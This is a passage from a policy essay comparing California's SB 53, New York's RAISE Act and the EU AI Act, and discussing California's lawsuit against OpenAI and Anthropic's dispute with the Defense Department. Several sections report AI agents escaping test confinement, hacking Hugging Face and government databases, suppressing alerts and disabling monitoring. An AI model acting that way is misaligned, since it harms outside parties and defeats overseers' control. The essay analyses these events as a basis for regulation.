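California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and signed the amendments in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

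The EU's AI Act regulates many uses of AI and has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The Act is binding, but its accompanying Code of Practice is voluntary. Companies that sign the Code can use it to show that they obey the Act, and the others must find another way to show this. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

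| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers with a model above 10²⁶ training operations and annual revenue above $500 million | The same | Developers of models with "systemic risk", normally those above 10²⁵ training operations, whatever their revenue |
| What they publish or submit | A safety framework, and a report on each new model with summaries of risk assessments | Much the same | A public summary of training data, and technical documents for regulators; the Code adds a safety framework and a risk report on each model |
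| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code |
| Whistleblowers | Special protection for staff who handle catastrophic risks | General state labour law | The EU's general whistleblower law, since August 2026 |
| Who enforces | Attorney general | Attorney general and an office in the Department of Financial Services | European Commission, through its AI Office |
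| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties since 2 August 2025, fines since 2 August 2026 |

The number of training operations roughly measures how much computing a company used to make a model. The European threshold is a tenth of the American one and has no minimum revenue, so it covers more companies. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the European market before August 2025 into compliance.

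### Disclosure, a company's own policy and public standards

A law can require a company to disclose what it does, to follow a policy it wrote itself, or to meet a standard set by public authorities. These duties protect the public to very different degrees. A company can launch a dangerous system and still comply with a disclosure rule, or with its own policy if that policy is lax enough.

SB 53's penalty clause shows which duties California chose. In the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the attorney general can seek a penalty from a large developer that does any of the following:

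- fails to publish or submit a required document
- makes a false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about following its framework
- fails to report an incident
- breaks its own framework

Three of these failures concern information, and the company writes the standard for the last one. The framework must describe how the company handles ten subjects, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its use of outside assessors and the risk that a model used internally will evade oversight. But the law does not set the thresholds, so a company that chose very high ones and described them honestly would comply.

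The company in the launch example sees a 1% chance of a $5 trillion disaster. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping control. If the disaster would happen in one of these ways, the company would have to publish a summary of its assessment by the time it launched, though it could redact details to protect trade secrets or security. It could then launch lawfully if its framework tolerated a 1% risk.

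This is still an improvement on corporate law. A stockholder in a public benefit corporation might obtain board minutes that mention the 1% estimate, but SB 53 would require the company to publish at least a summary of it, which anyone could read, including rivals, journalists and legislators.

Both states considered going further. California's SB 1047 would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Eight of the state's members of Congress had intervened over the bill, an unusual step, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. New York's legislature passed a similar ban in June 2025, but the amendments removed it. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that they replaced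 much of the bill with language like that of the law California enacted.

There is a good argument for starting with disclosure. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describes an "evidence dilemma": a government that acts too early may entrench ineffective rules, and one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence that better rules would need. It lets companies design their own safety practices because they have most of the expertise, and gives public bodies a chance to check the results. Illinois has since followed the same approach. (Two contributors to that report have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI.)

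The argument was stronger in 2025. AI agents have since broken into other companies' systems, so lawmakers no longer have to guess whether this can happen. They could already require basic precautions, such as isolating dangerous tests and monitoring them continuously, without knowing exactly how capable the next model will be. Ziosi also thinks California will have to go beyond SB 53 by getting fuller reports of serious incidents and preparing for AI that automates its own development.

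The AI Act comes closer to a public standard. Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to test those models, assess and mitigate the risks, and maintain adequate cybersecurity, even if a company's own policy requires less. But these duties are vague, and the Code specifies them largely by having each company define its own risk levels and decide which are acceptable. A company that signs the Code promises not to proceed if it finds the risk unacceptable.

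Europe's main advantage over California is that its regulator, the AI Office, can conclude that a company's framework is too weak to satisfy the AI Act. Under SB 53, California's attorney general can check that a framework covers the required subjects and that the company followed it, but can't demand a stricter one.

### Can any authority stop a release?

Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires companies to get permission before releasing a model. SB 53 allows only the attorney general to seek a civil penalty in court, and it gives no official the power to delay a launch. The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's nonprofit has more power over the release of OpenAI's models than either state law gives a public authority.

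Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from a developer and obtain access to its model to evaluate it, either itself or through appointed experts. Article 93 allows the Commission to require the developer to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A developer that refuses faces a fine.

But the Commission does not approve models in advance. Under the Code, a developer normally sends its risk report by the time it releases the model and doesn't have to wait for an answer, so the Commission would probably act only after people had begun using the model. A recall works reasonably well for a product that a company runs on its own computers, because the company can switch off access, but it would do little about a model whose weights anyone can download or about harm that had already happened.

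The Commission's order would also cover only the European market, so the developer could keep selling the model elsewhere. Because Europe is a valuable market, a company might change the model everywhere rather than maintain two versions, but it might instead launch in Europe later.

None of the three laws deals well with models that stay inside a company. SB 53 requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of risks from internal use, normally every three months. The summaries give the state some warning, but they are confidential, and the office cannot order a company to stop a test. The AI Act's duties mainly concern models on the European market. Even a strict system for approving releases could therefore have missed the model behind the Hugging Face attack.

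### Penalties compared with income

OpenAI reportedly took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. As a share of that, the largest penalty for one violation of SB 53 is:

$1 million ÷ $10 billion = 0.01%.

At that rate of income, the company would earn the money back in about 13 minutes, and it would earn back New York's maximum fine for a repeat violation in about 40. Legislators originally approved fines of $10 million and $30 million, but the amendments cut both by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

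Four such quarters would make annual turnover of $40 billion, for which the European maximum is:

3% × $40 billion = $1.2 billion.

This fine is 1,200 times California's maximum for one violation, but it might not change the decision in the launch example. The company expects to gain $5 billion from the launch after allowing for the risk of disaster. Even if it were certain to pay the full European fine, it would still expect to gain $3.8 billion. A Commission order to withdraw the model could cost more, because the company would also lose its European sales.

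The American penalties are per violation, so a company that repeatedly broke the law could owe more, but it would take 10,000 violations of SB 53 to match the $10 billion that the launch would earn. An official finding that a company had lied about safety would also damage its reputation and help people suing it for other reasons. For a listed company such as Anthropic, that could cost far more than the penalty. Small fines can therefore work tolerably well for disclosure duties, which cost little to obey, but they are much too small to make a company give up a profitable launch.

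SB 53 also has a gap in its penalties for smaller companies. A startup that trains a model above the computing threshold but has less than $500 million in revenue must report serious incidents and not make false statements about catastrophic risk, but the penalty clause applies only to large developers. A well-funded laboratory with almost no sales could therefore train a very capable model and face no penalty under that clause for hiding an incident.

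### Protection for whistleblowers

Regulators depend heavily on employees, because outsiders rarely know which documents to ask for. SB 53 forbids developers to punish certain staff for reporting a violation of the law or a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The protection covers reports to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company. If an employee shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. This rule could matter to safety staff like those OpenAI dismissed in October, if any of them had made a protected report.

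SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments that narrowed eligibility. An engineer who maintains servers and happens to see AI agents using the internet without permission might not qualify. California's general whistleblower law covers other employees, but it mainly protects people who report that their employer has broken a law. SB 53 makes few dangerous decisions illegal, so such an engineer would have little protection for reporting a dangerous but lawful release.

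Large developers must also run an internal channel where staff who handle these risks can make anonymous reports. They must give the person who made a report monthly updates and share reports with directors at least every quarter, excluding any director accused in the report. This gives a board a source of bad news that doesn't depend on the chief executive, which OpenAI's directors lacked in 2023. But an emergency can move faster than that. OpenAI restarted its tests in July four days before agents broke into Hugging Face.

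### The first tests of SB 53

According to Pho, state officials said the Hugging Face attack, which came about six months after SB 53 took effect, did not meet the law's reporting threshold. The law counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. It also counts harm from a catastrophic risk, but that requires mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. On the officials' reading, OpenAI did not have to tell the state about the attack.

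Another reporting category might have applied. A developer must report a model that deceives it to evade controls or monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test meant to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The agents had left their confinement during a test of hacking ability, so lawyers could argue about whether either condition was met. In October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). That looks closer to what the category describes. The public can't check whether OpenAI reported this to the state, because the law exempts incident reports from public records requests. The Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymous totals, starting in 2027.

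A lower threshold would have helped the state but might not have prevented the attack. The reporting period starts when a company discovers an incident, and OpenAI did not understand the warning signs in May and June. It realised that its models had attacked Hugging Face only after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the break-in.

In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Pho reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53 and SB 1047, thinks Governor Newsom should have signed SB 1047 instead. On 18 September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop safety regulations for AI (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). Those regulations could become California's first public standard for how safely companies must develop advanced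 AI, depending on what the agencies write and how much authority existing statutes give them.

A company's duty to follow its own framework has had two public tests, both involving OpenAI. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI had treated the model as highly capable in cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework therefore required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, and that OpenAI had released it without them. OpenAI conceded that the wording was ambiguous but said the requirement was meant only for models that could also work independently for long periods, which it believed this one could not.

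OpenAI may have intended its reading from the start, but the dispute shows how hard it is to enforce a rule that the accused company wrote. The company can explain what an unclear sentence meant and then rewrite it. SB 53 requires it to publish and justify any material change within 30 days, so the public can at least see when it weakens a commitment. Not For Private Gain points out that SB 53's penalties now apply to the narrower framework OpenAI published in May, which says the company "may" seek outside input, whereas the older one calls for outside evaluations.

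The second claim concerned Astra, the model OpenAI released in September. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Midas Project accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control. If the accusation is true, the breach should be easier to prove than the one alleged in February, since a court would mainly have to compare a promise with what the company published. Bonta does not appear to have sought a penalty under SB 53 over either model.

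### California v. OpenAI

When Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, he relied on much older laws. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law in its heading, but not SB 53. The defendants are OpenAI's business and the OpenAI Foundation, which was supposed to keep the company safe and which Bonta also supervises under charity law.

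The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and assured the public that it tested dangerous models under strict control while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. A public nuisance interferes with rights that a whole community shares. Bonta argues that OpenAI's tests endanger anyone who relies on an internet-connected computer, and that these people should not have to pay to protect themselves from a company's experiments.

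The complaint also describes attacks by OpenAI's agents on other targets, including foreign government databases that held sensitive health information. OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Some of the undisclosed incidents may have been trivial, and the complaint gives only one side's account, on which no court has yet ruled.

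Bonta served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September. The complaint says that OpenAI responded with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents. OpenAI says it has cooperated constructively. If the complaint is accurate, the state got far less than it asked for, even with a subpoena. A court can now order the company to hand over documents and punish it for refusing, and the company's own guardians have no comparable power.

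OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit singles the company out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. The incidents at Anthropic and Meta give this objection some basis, but OpenAI's case was more serious. Bonta's office has said that it is monitoring the whole industry's compliance with California law (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

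The financial penalty could be tiny or very large. The Unfair Competition Law allows $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each for both defendants, the total would be:

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000.

Courts can also count violations in other ways, for example by how many times a company misled people. A California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson in 2022, mostly by counting misleading communications about its medical implants. Bonta also wants OpenAI to return money it obtained improperly and to surrender profits from the alleged violations. OpenAI runs at a loss, so a court would have to decide what those profits were.

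The orders Bonta seeks may matter more than the money. A judge could require OpenAI to isolate its tests, monitor them and stop them when agents escape. Such an order would set a public standard for one company, which SB 53 does not do. The nuisance claim is harder to predict because judges have disagreed about how broadly the doctrine applies. California's courts applied it to companies that had promoted lead paint, but local governments brought that case in 2000 and the companies did not settle until 2019. A judge can grant temporary orders much sooner if the state shows an urgent need.

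Other states can use similar laws. Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June 2026, accusing them of putting speed and profit ahead of users' safety, according to the Florida Attorney General. The case concerns harm to ChatGPT users, including children. The two suits suggest that general consumer law currently gives American officials more ways to act against an AI company than AI-specific laws do. But officials normally use consumer law after people have been harmed or misled, and it gives careful companies little guidance about what they must do beforehand.

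### Enforcement in Europe

The Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until 2 August 2026. In the year before that, the AI Office worked informally with companies that had signed the Code and did not treat incomplete compliance as a broken promise. The Commission does not appear to have fined a model developer or ordered a model withdrawn since August 2026.

After four months, it is too soon to call this a failure. The Commission opened a case against X, Musk's social media company, under a different law in December 2023 and imposed its first fine, of €120 million, two years later. If AI cases take as long, several generations of models will appear before the first case ends. The AI Office can demand documents and negotiate changes much faster, and a company may give way to avoid a formal case. As with Anthropic's trustees, outsiders would see little of this influence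 even if it worked well.

### Washington and the state laws

The federal government could still override the state laws, because under the US Constitution a valid federal law prevails over a conflicting state law. This is called preemption. SB 53 expressly gives way to federal law in such cases. It also lets California accept a federal reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is at least as strict.

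Supporters of preemption in Congress first proposed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal from a budget bill in July 2025, and an attempt to revive it in that year's defence bill also failed. In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws. According to IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, the order relies on Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding. The president cannot repeal a state's law by himself, so the Justice Department has to persuade judges that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with an existing federal one. The threat to funding may still discourage other states from legislating.

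The case for preemption is reasonable because AI models cross state borders, and fifty sets of rules could waste effort without making anyone safer. A company may already have to report the same incident within 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California. But this burden is small for a company with revenue above $500 million, and New York copied much of California's text to make compliance easier. According to the Davis Polk summary of the RAISE Act, New York, too, can accept federal rules as an alternative for reporting incidents. Both states have therefore already allowed for a national system, but Congress has not created one.

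Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. Their leaders will decide which bills come to a vote and can use committees to demand documents and testimony from AI companies. A law that cancels the states' AI rules without replacing them is now much less likely to pass. But Trump can veto a strong federal law, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in both houses to override him, so any new statute will probably require a compromise.

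The obvious compromise would be for Congress to set a national standard and override state AI laws. Its value would depend on the duties in the standard. If Congress required outside tests before release and let an agency block dangerous models, as Amodei has proposed, the public would gain much more than it lost by giving up SB 53. If Congress only copied California's disclosure duties and cancelled every other state rule on AI, companies would report under one set of rules instead of several. A broadly written preemption clause might also stop states from using general consumer and nuisance laws against AI companies, as California is now doing against OpenAI.

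## What can democratic institutions provide that a company cannot, and where do they fail?

A national AI law would apply to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google alike, whatever their charters say. A company cannot bind its competitors by improving its own structure. It also cannot guarantee payment for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth, or permanently give outsiders the power to demand information or the public a vote. Legislatures and courts can do most of this, but they often act late or badly, and officials can use the same powers to punish a company they dislike.

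The table applies the seven tests to the strongest private arrangements so far, laws now in force, and a law that a legislature could realistically write. The law in the last column combines Amodei's proposal for aviation-style testing with stricter liability.

| Test | Private structure | Present law | Possible law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard? | The company | Mostly the company, though the EU's AI Act adds broad duties | A public authority, with advice from companies and outside experts |
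| Can outsiders compel information? | Only as far as the company has agreed | Yes, through required reports, subpoenas and the European Commission's powers | Yes, with regular inspections that include models used internally |
| Who can stop a dangerous act? | OpenAI's safety committee or Anthropic's board, before release | The Commission after release, or a court if someone sues | A public authority, before release |
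| What sanctions and compensation follow? | Managers or directors may lose their posts; victims get nothing | Small American fines, larger European ones, and lawsuits by victims | Fines larger than the expected gain, and compulsory insurance |
| Does it cover every firm? | No | Large developers that operate in California or the EU, and soon New York | Every large developer in the country; others only by treaty |
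| Can those under the rule undo it? | Often, by amending a charter or policy | No, but they can lobby for changes | No, but they can lobby for changes |
| Can the public change the rule or the people who apply it? | No, except partly through OpenAI's agreements with two states | Yes, through elections, though foreigners have no vote | The same |

OpenAI's committee can halt a release without going to court, which puts private structures ahead of American law on one of the most important tests. A legislature could give an official the same power, but a company cannot close its own gaps by redesigning its structure.

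### Four gaps a charter cannot close

A charter binds only the company that adopts it. In the earlier launch example, one company's decision to hold back reduced society's expected loss of $40 billion by only $4 billion, because a rival was 90% likely to launch instead. A law that stopped both companies would prevent the whole expected loss.

A company can voluntarily open its files to outsiders, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done with independent assessors. But the company chooses the assessors and can usually end the arrangement. A long contract would make that harder, but the assessors would need a court to enforce it, so the protection would again come from a public institution.

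A company can compensate victims only as far as its wealth and insurance allow. Johns-Manville, once the largest American asbestos producer, went bankrupt in 1982. Since 1995 the trust that took over its debts to victims has paid a tenth or less of the accepted value of their claims. An AI company could buy insurance or set money aside, but a company worth $500 billion could not cover $5 trillion of damage. A legislature can make every developer pay into a common fund and can add tax money. But $5 trillion is roughly what the US government collects in a year, so nobody can fully compensate the victims of a disaster that large, and prevention matters far more.

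A company could also let the public elect some of its trustees, or choose them by lot as courts choose jurors. Either would be better than having trustees appoint one another. But the company would decide who could vote and on what, and it could stop holding the votes. In 2023 Anthropic and a nonprofit invited about 1,000 Americans to help write principles for a research model. Anthropic decided what to ask them and what to do with their answers. The philosophers Acosta-Navas, Kugelberg and Lin call such projects promising, but argue that "democratizing AI" should mean governing it collectively and that each project should be measured against that ideal.

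### Who authorised the trustees?

Ben Bernanke has held great power over the public in two unelected posts, as chair of the Federal Reserve and as a trustee of Anthropic. As chair, he could raise or lower interest rates for the whole country. A president nominated him, and the Senate confirmed him for a second term in 2010 by 70 votes to 30, after a bitter argument over bank rescues. Congress set the Federal Reserve's goals, could summon him to explain himself, and could change the law. At Anthropic, the other trustees chose him. He is no less able or honest than before, but the people who would suffer from a mistake did not choose him, even indirectly, and can't replace him.

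Political philosophers have long separated the quality of a decision from the right to make it. In his 2008 book *Democratic Authority*, David Estlund imagines a citizen answering an expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Philip Pettit argues that people are unfree if somebody can interfere in their lives at will, even if that person is kind, because they depend on that person's continued goodwill. The public depends in this way on Anthropic's trustees and OpenAI's foundation directors, who can change their minds about how much risk is acceptable without the public's consent.

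Businesses regularly make decisions that affect outsiders without giving them a vote. Nobody expects to elect a carmaker's directors, for example, but the public has some say in how dangerous a car may be because carmakers must meet safety standards that elected governments set. Trustees would pose much less of a problem if they worked within similar limits.

National law also has a legitimacy problem. About 96% of the world's people live outside the United States, and they can remove neither a member of Congress nor a trustee. If everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it, an American statute only partly meets that standard. It is still a considerable improvement, because it gives more than 300 million people some influence, and their government can negotiate with other governments.

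Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, raises five objections to involving more people directly in more decisions about AI. He argues that the demand for this does not respond to a real need for legitimacy, that such involvement duplicates existing institutions, and that it takes time and money, which can itself cause injustice. He adds that popular participation can produce its own moral mistakes and is the wrong remedy for the injustices that prompt the demand.

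These are good reasons not to hold a referendum on every model, but they do not favour self-appointed trustees, since Himmelreich would rather improve the democratic quality of the officials and agencies that carry out public decisions. *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons* (Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues, 2025) rejects eight sceptical arguments as plausible at first sight but mistaken. It also notes that people still disagree about what democratising AI means. This explains part of the dispute, since a critic of mass participation may want much the same thing as a supporter of elected lawmakers.

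Congress and the Federal Reserve divide their work in a way that seems sensible for AI too. Congress set the goals of high employment and stable prices, and the Federal Reserve's experts decide which interest rate serves them. Legislators could similarly decide how large a risk of catastrophe the public will tolerate, and experts could estimate whether a particular model exceeds it. The invented company's engineers are the right people to work out that the risk is 1%, but their knowledge gives them no special right to decide that 1% is acceptable for everyone else.

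### What earlier technologies suggest

Leo Strine is a former chief justice of Delaware and before that led the court that hears most of the state's corporate cases, so he knows the law behind OpenAI's and Anthropic's structures as well as almost anyone. Yet Strine (2025), in *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future*, argues that the most important limits on AI companies must come from outside them.

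Strine cites companies that made money from tobacco, asbestos, opioids, leaded petrol and PFAS (industrial chemicals that persist in the environment) while the public bore much of the harm. He calls it nonsense to say, as economists often do, that shareholders are paid only after a company has met all its other obligations. Shareholders often recover their whole investment and more from companies that never repay the damage. He compares a market that allows this to a badly refereed football match, in which even the cleanest players are committing fouls by the second half to survive.

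He would start with strict liability, under which a company whose AI injured someone would have to pay even if the victim could not prove carelessness. Later, companies might earn a defence by showing with reliable evidence that their system was safe, and safer than human judgement alone. Not understanding how the system worked would never be an excuse. If the company responsible could not pay, its parent would have to, and as a last resort so would its individual investors.

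That last step would remove the main distortion in the launch example. The company tolerated a risk of up to 2% because its owners could lose no more than $500 billion. If they were liable for all the damage, their break-even risk would be:

$10 billion ÷ $5 trillion = 0.2%.

If investors were liable for all the harm their company caused, their interest in avoiding that harm would match society's. In practice, neither the company nor its investors could pay for very large harms, and the rule would make pension savers liable for decisions they had never heard of. But even partial liability beyond the company's own value would lower the risk it was willing to take.

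Strine's examples also show how slowly governments can act. American companies began selling leaded petrol in 1923, and the United States did not ban it for ordinary cars until 1996. The surgeon general reported in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer, but the Food and Drug Administration did not gain the power to regulate cigarettes until 2009. Public rules and lawsuits eventually did more than the companies' boards to reduce the harm, but only after millions of people had died. Regulation that arrives this late would be of little use against AI, and strict liability alone would not be enough, because it takes effect only after someone has been hurt.

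Strine blames part of the delay on companies' political power. Since the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* decision in 2010, American companies have been able to spend shareholders' money freely on elections. He would require a large majority of stockholders to approve any plan for political spending, ban company donations to partisan committees, and make directors confirm that the recipients' views match the company's stated values. He warns that companies will otherwise weaken American law, which will undermine Europe's.

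Strine's remedy would cover only part of the money in AI politics. Leading the Future, a fund that opposes strict state rules on AI, started in 2025 with more than $100 million. Its backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave his own money, so a rule about company funds would not have stopped him. The rule would apply to Anthropic's gift of $20 million in 2026 to a group that supports AI safeguards. Many people who worry about AI will prefer Anthropic's cause, but both gifts use wealth from AI to influence the laws that govern it.

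### Why public institutions often fall short

The European Commission proposed the AI Act more than five years before it could fine developers of general-purpose models. ChatGPT was released in the meantime, and legislators had to add rules for models like it during negotiations. A company can change its safety policy in an afternoon. That speed helps when a new danger appears, but it also let Anthropic narrow its safeguards shortly before it first had to apply them.

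Governments also struggle to hire people who understand the technology. The standard federal pay scale in the United States stops below $200,000 a year, and leading AI researchers can earn many times that. People with the right experience are so scarce that Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's safety committee, also advises the US government's centre for AI standards. His conflict of interest keeps him out of the centre's model evaluations, where he could probably help most. Officials who know less might block harmless models or, more likely, accept a company's reassurances.

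Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains so much influence over its regulator that the rules serve the industry. It can weaken rules or make them so expensive to follow that only the largest companies can compete. Lobbying probably played a part when New York weakened the RAISE Act before it took effect, but nobody can say how much, because the governor also wanted the law to match California's.

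In *Big Tech's Big Lie*, De Brún and Satija treat AI companies' own structures as part of their lobbying. They argue that public benefit status helps the companies appear virtuous and so avoid regulation, and that chief executives who tour parliaments favour regulation only on their own terms. The idea that companies adopt this status to avoid regulation is weak in Anthropic's case, since it became a public benefit corporation in 2021, before most politicians were considering AI laws. It is more plausible that the status has that effect, because a legislator who believes that trustees already protect the public has less reason to spend time on a difficult bill.

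National borders limit even a well-written law. Strine expects some small countries to attract AI companies by promising to shield their owners from liability, much as tax havens shield profits from tax. A dangerous model can also cause harm in countries that had no say in its release. Private governance doesn't solve this problem, because a company in a permissive country doesn't have to appoint trustees either. Governments can at least sign treaties and restrict access to their markets.

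The most serious objection to relying on the state is that officials may abuse their power. A government strong enough to stop a reckless AI company could also punish a careful one for criticising officials. In February 2026, the US government gave Anthropic reason to think it had been punished in this way.

### The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Defense Department (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) gave Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users always barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human decision. The department accepted these limits at first and gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. The U.S. District Court for the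 Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the relationship broke down.

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on surveillance. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare, and that AI enables forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

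On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei three days to agree. If he refused, the department would declare Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. It might instead use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without limits. As the court later observed, the two threats contradict each other, because one treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

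Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump called it a "radical left, woke company" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. Within days, formal orders under two laws excluded the company from defence systems, and Anthropic challenged them in two courts.

On 27 August the court in California ruled for Anthropic. Judge Rita Lin found that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond. A 2010 law on supply chains covers sabotage and subversion by an adversary, and she found no evidence of either. Anthropic had no way to alter or shut down a model once the department had installed it. The government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum. The official who wrote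 it was still negotiating on 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, and told Amodei by email that they were "very close". Lin added that the department was free to choose another supplier.

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, applied a broader 2018 law and reached the opposite result by two votes to one. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that the law covers anyone who might manipulate a product so that it refuses to work, whatever their motive. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the department cannot keep using old versions for ever. The majority also found that the department had excluded Anthropic because the company rejected a contract term, not because of its opinions about AI.

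Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading the law as aimed at deceptive and subversive acts, not at a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits the government dislikes. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting the secretary's demands and risking the label.

Both rulings stand because they concern different laws. The designation under the 2010 law is void, but the exclusion under the 2018 law remains in force. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Seventeen former national security officials, including Avril Haines, Susan Rice and Jake Sullivan, supported the request, warning that the ruling would let any administration "punish any company that falls out of favor" (Vincent 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge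 D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, wrote on 20 November that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

The officials' concern is reasonable. Every AI company can train the next version of its model to refuse certain tasks. If that ability is enough to create a supply chain risk, the law could apply to any of these companies, and the defence secretary would choose which ones to exclude.

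### Did Anthropic check the government or overrule it?

According to Lawfare, the department's technology chief, Emil Michael, called Anthropic's position "undemocratic" and said that no company should dictate policies "above and beyond what Congress has passed". An opinion article in The Washington Times (2026) argues that elected leaders, unlike private contractors, answer to voters for the use of force. The same legitimacy argument counts against self-appointed trustees, and it would be inconsistent to drop it here because the company's limits seem attractive.

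Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons company Anduril, argues that even a rule against targeting innocent civilians requires someone to judge who is a civilian and what counts as targeting, so a supplier that writes the rule gains a say in military decisions. Wiblin (2026), a podcast host who defends Anthropic, accepts that this could be a good reason for the department to end the contract. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, thinks the California court underestimated the uncertainty created when a supplier of essential technology reserves control over lawful uses.

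Anthropic had little actual control. Its usage limits were promises in a contract, and it could not see how the department used Claude, enforce the limits through the software or switch the system off during an operation. Michael's account of a meeting in December 2025 is disputed but more troubling. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders told the department to call for permission if it ever needed an exception to one of the limits. If both sides had adopted that arrangement, a company executive might have had to approve a military action as it happened, which no democracy should want. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage limits.

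Wiblin's main reply to the charge is that refusing to do work is different from governing. In a free country, the government can't normally force people to help with projects they think are wrong. He also cites a YouGov/Economist poll in which Americans were nearly twice as likely to support AI companies' restrictions on military use as to say the military should use the tools however it wants. The poll is a good reason for Congress to consider such limits itself, but it doesn't give Anthropic a mandate, because nobody can vote the company out if opinion changes.

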